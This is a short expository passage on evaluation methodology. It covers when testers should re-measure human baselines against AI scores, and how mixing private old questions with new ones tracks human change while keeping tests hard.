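If a system has a large lead, testers may not need to measure people again. When the system scores 95 and people score 40, a few points of human progress won't change the result. But if the system scores 75 and people score 70, with human scores rising by 1 point a year, the lead could disappear in five years. Testers should measure people again after changing the questions, even if only a few months have passed.

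When testers measure a new group of people to update a human baseline, they should mix some of the old questions with the new ones. The group's answers to the old questions would show how much people had changed, while the new questions would keep the test difficult enough for current models. Testers would have to keep the old questions private, since both people and AI systems do better on questions whose answers they have already seen.
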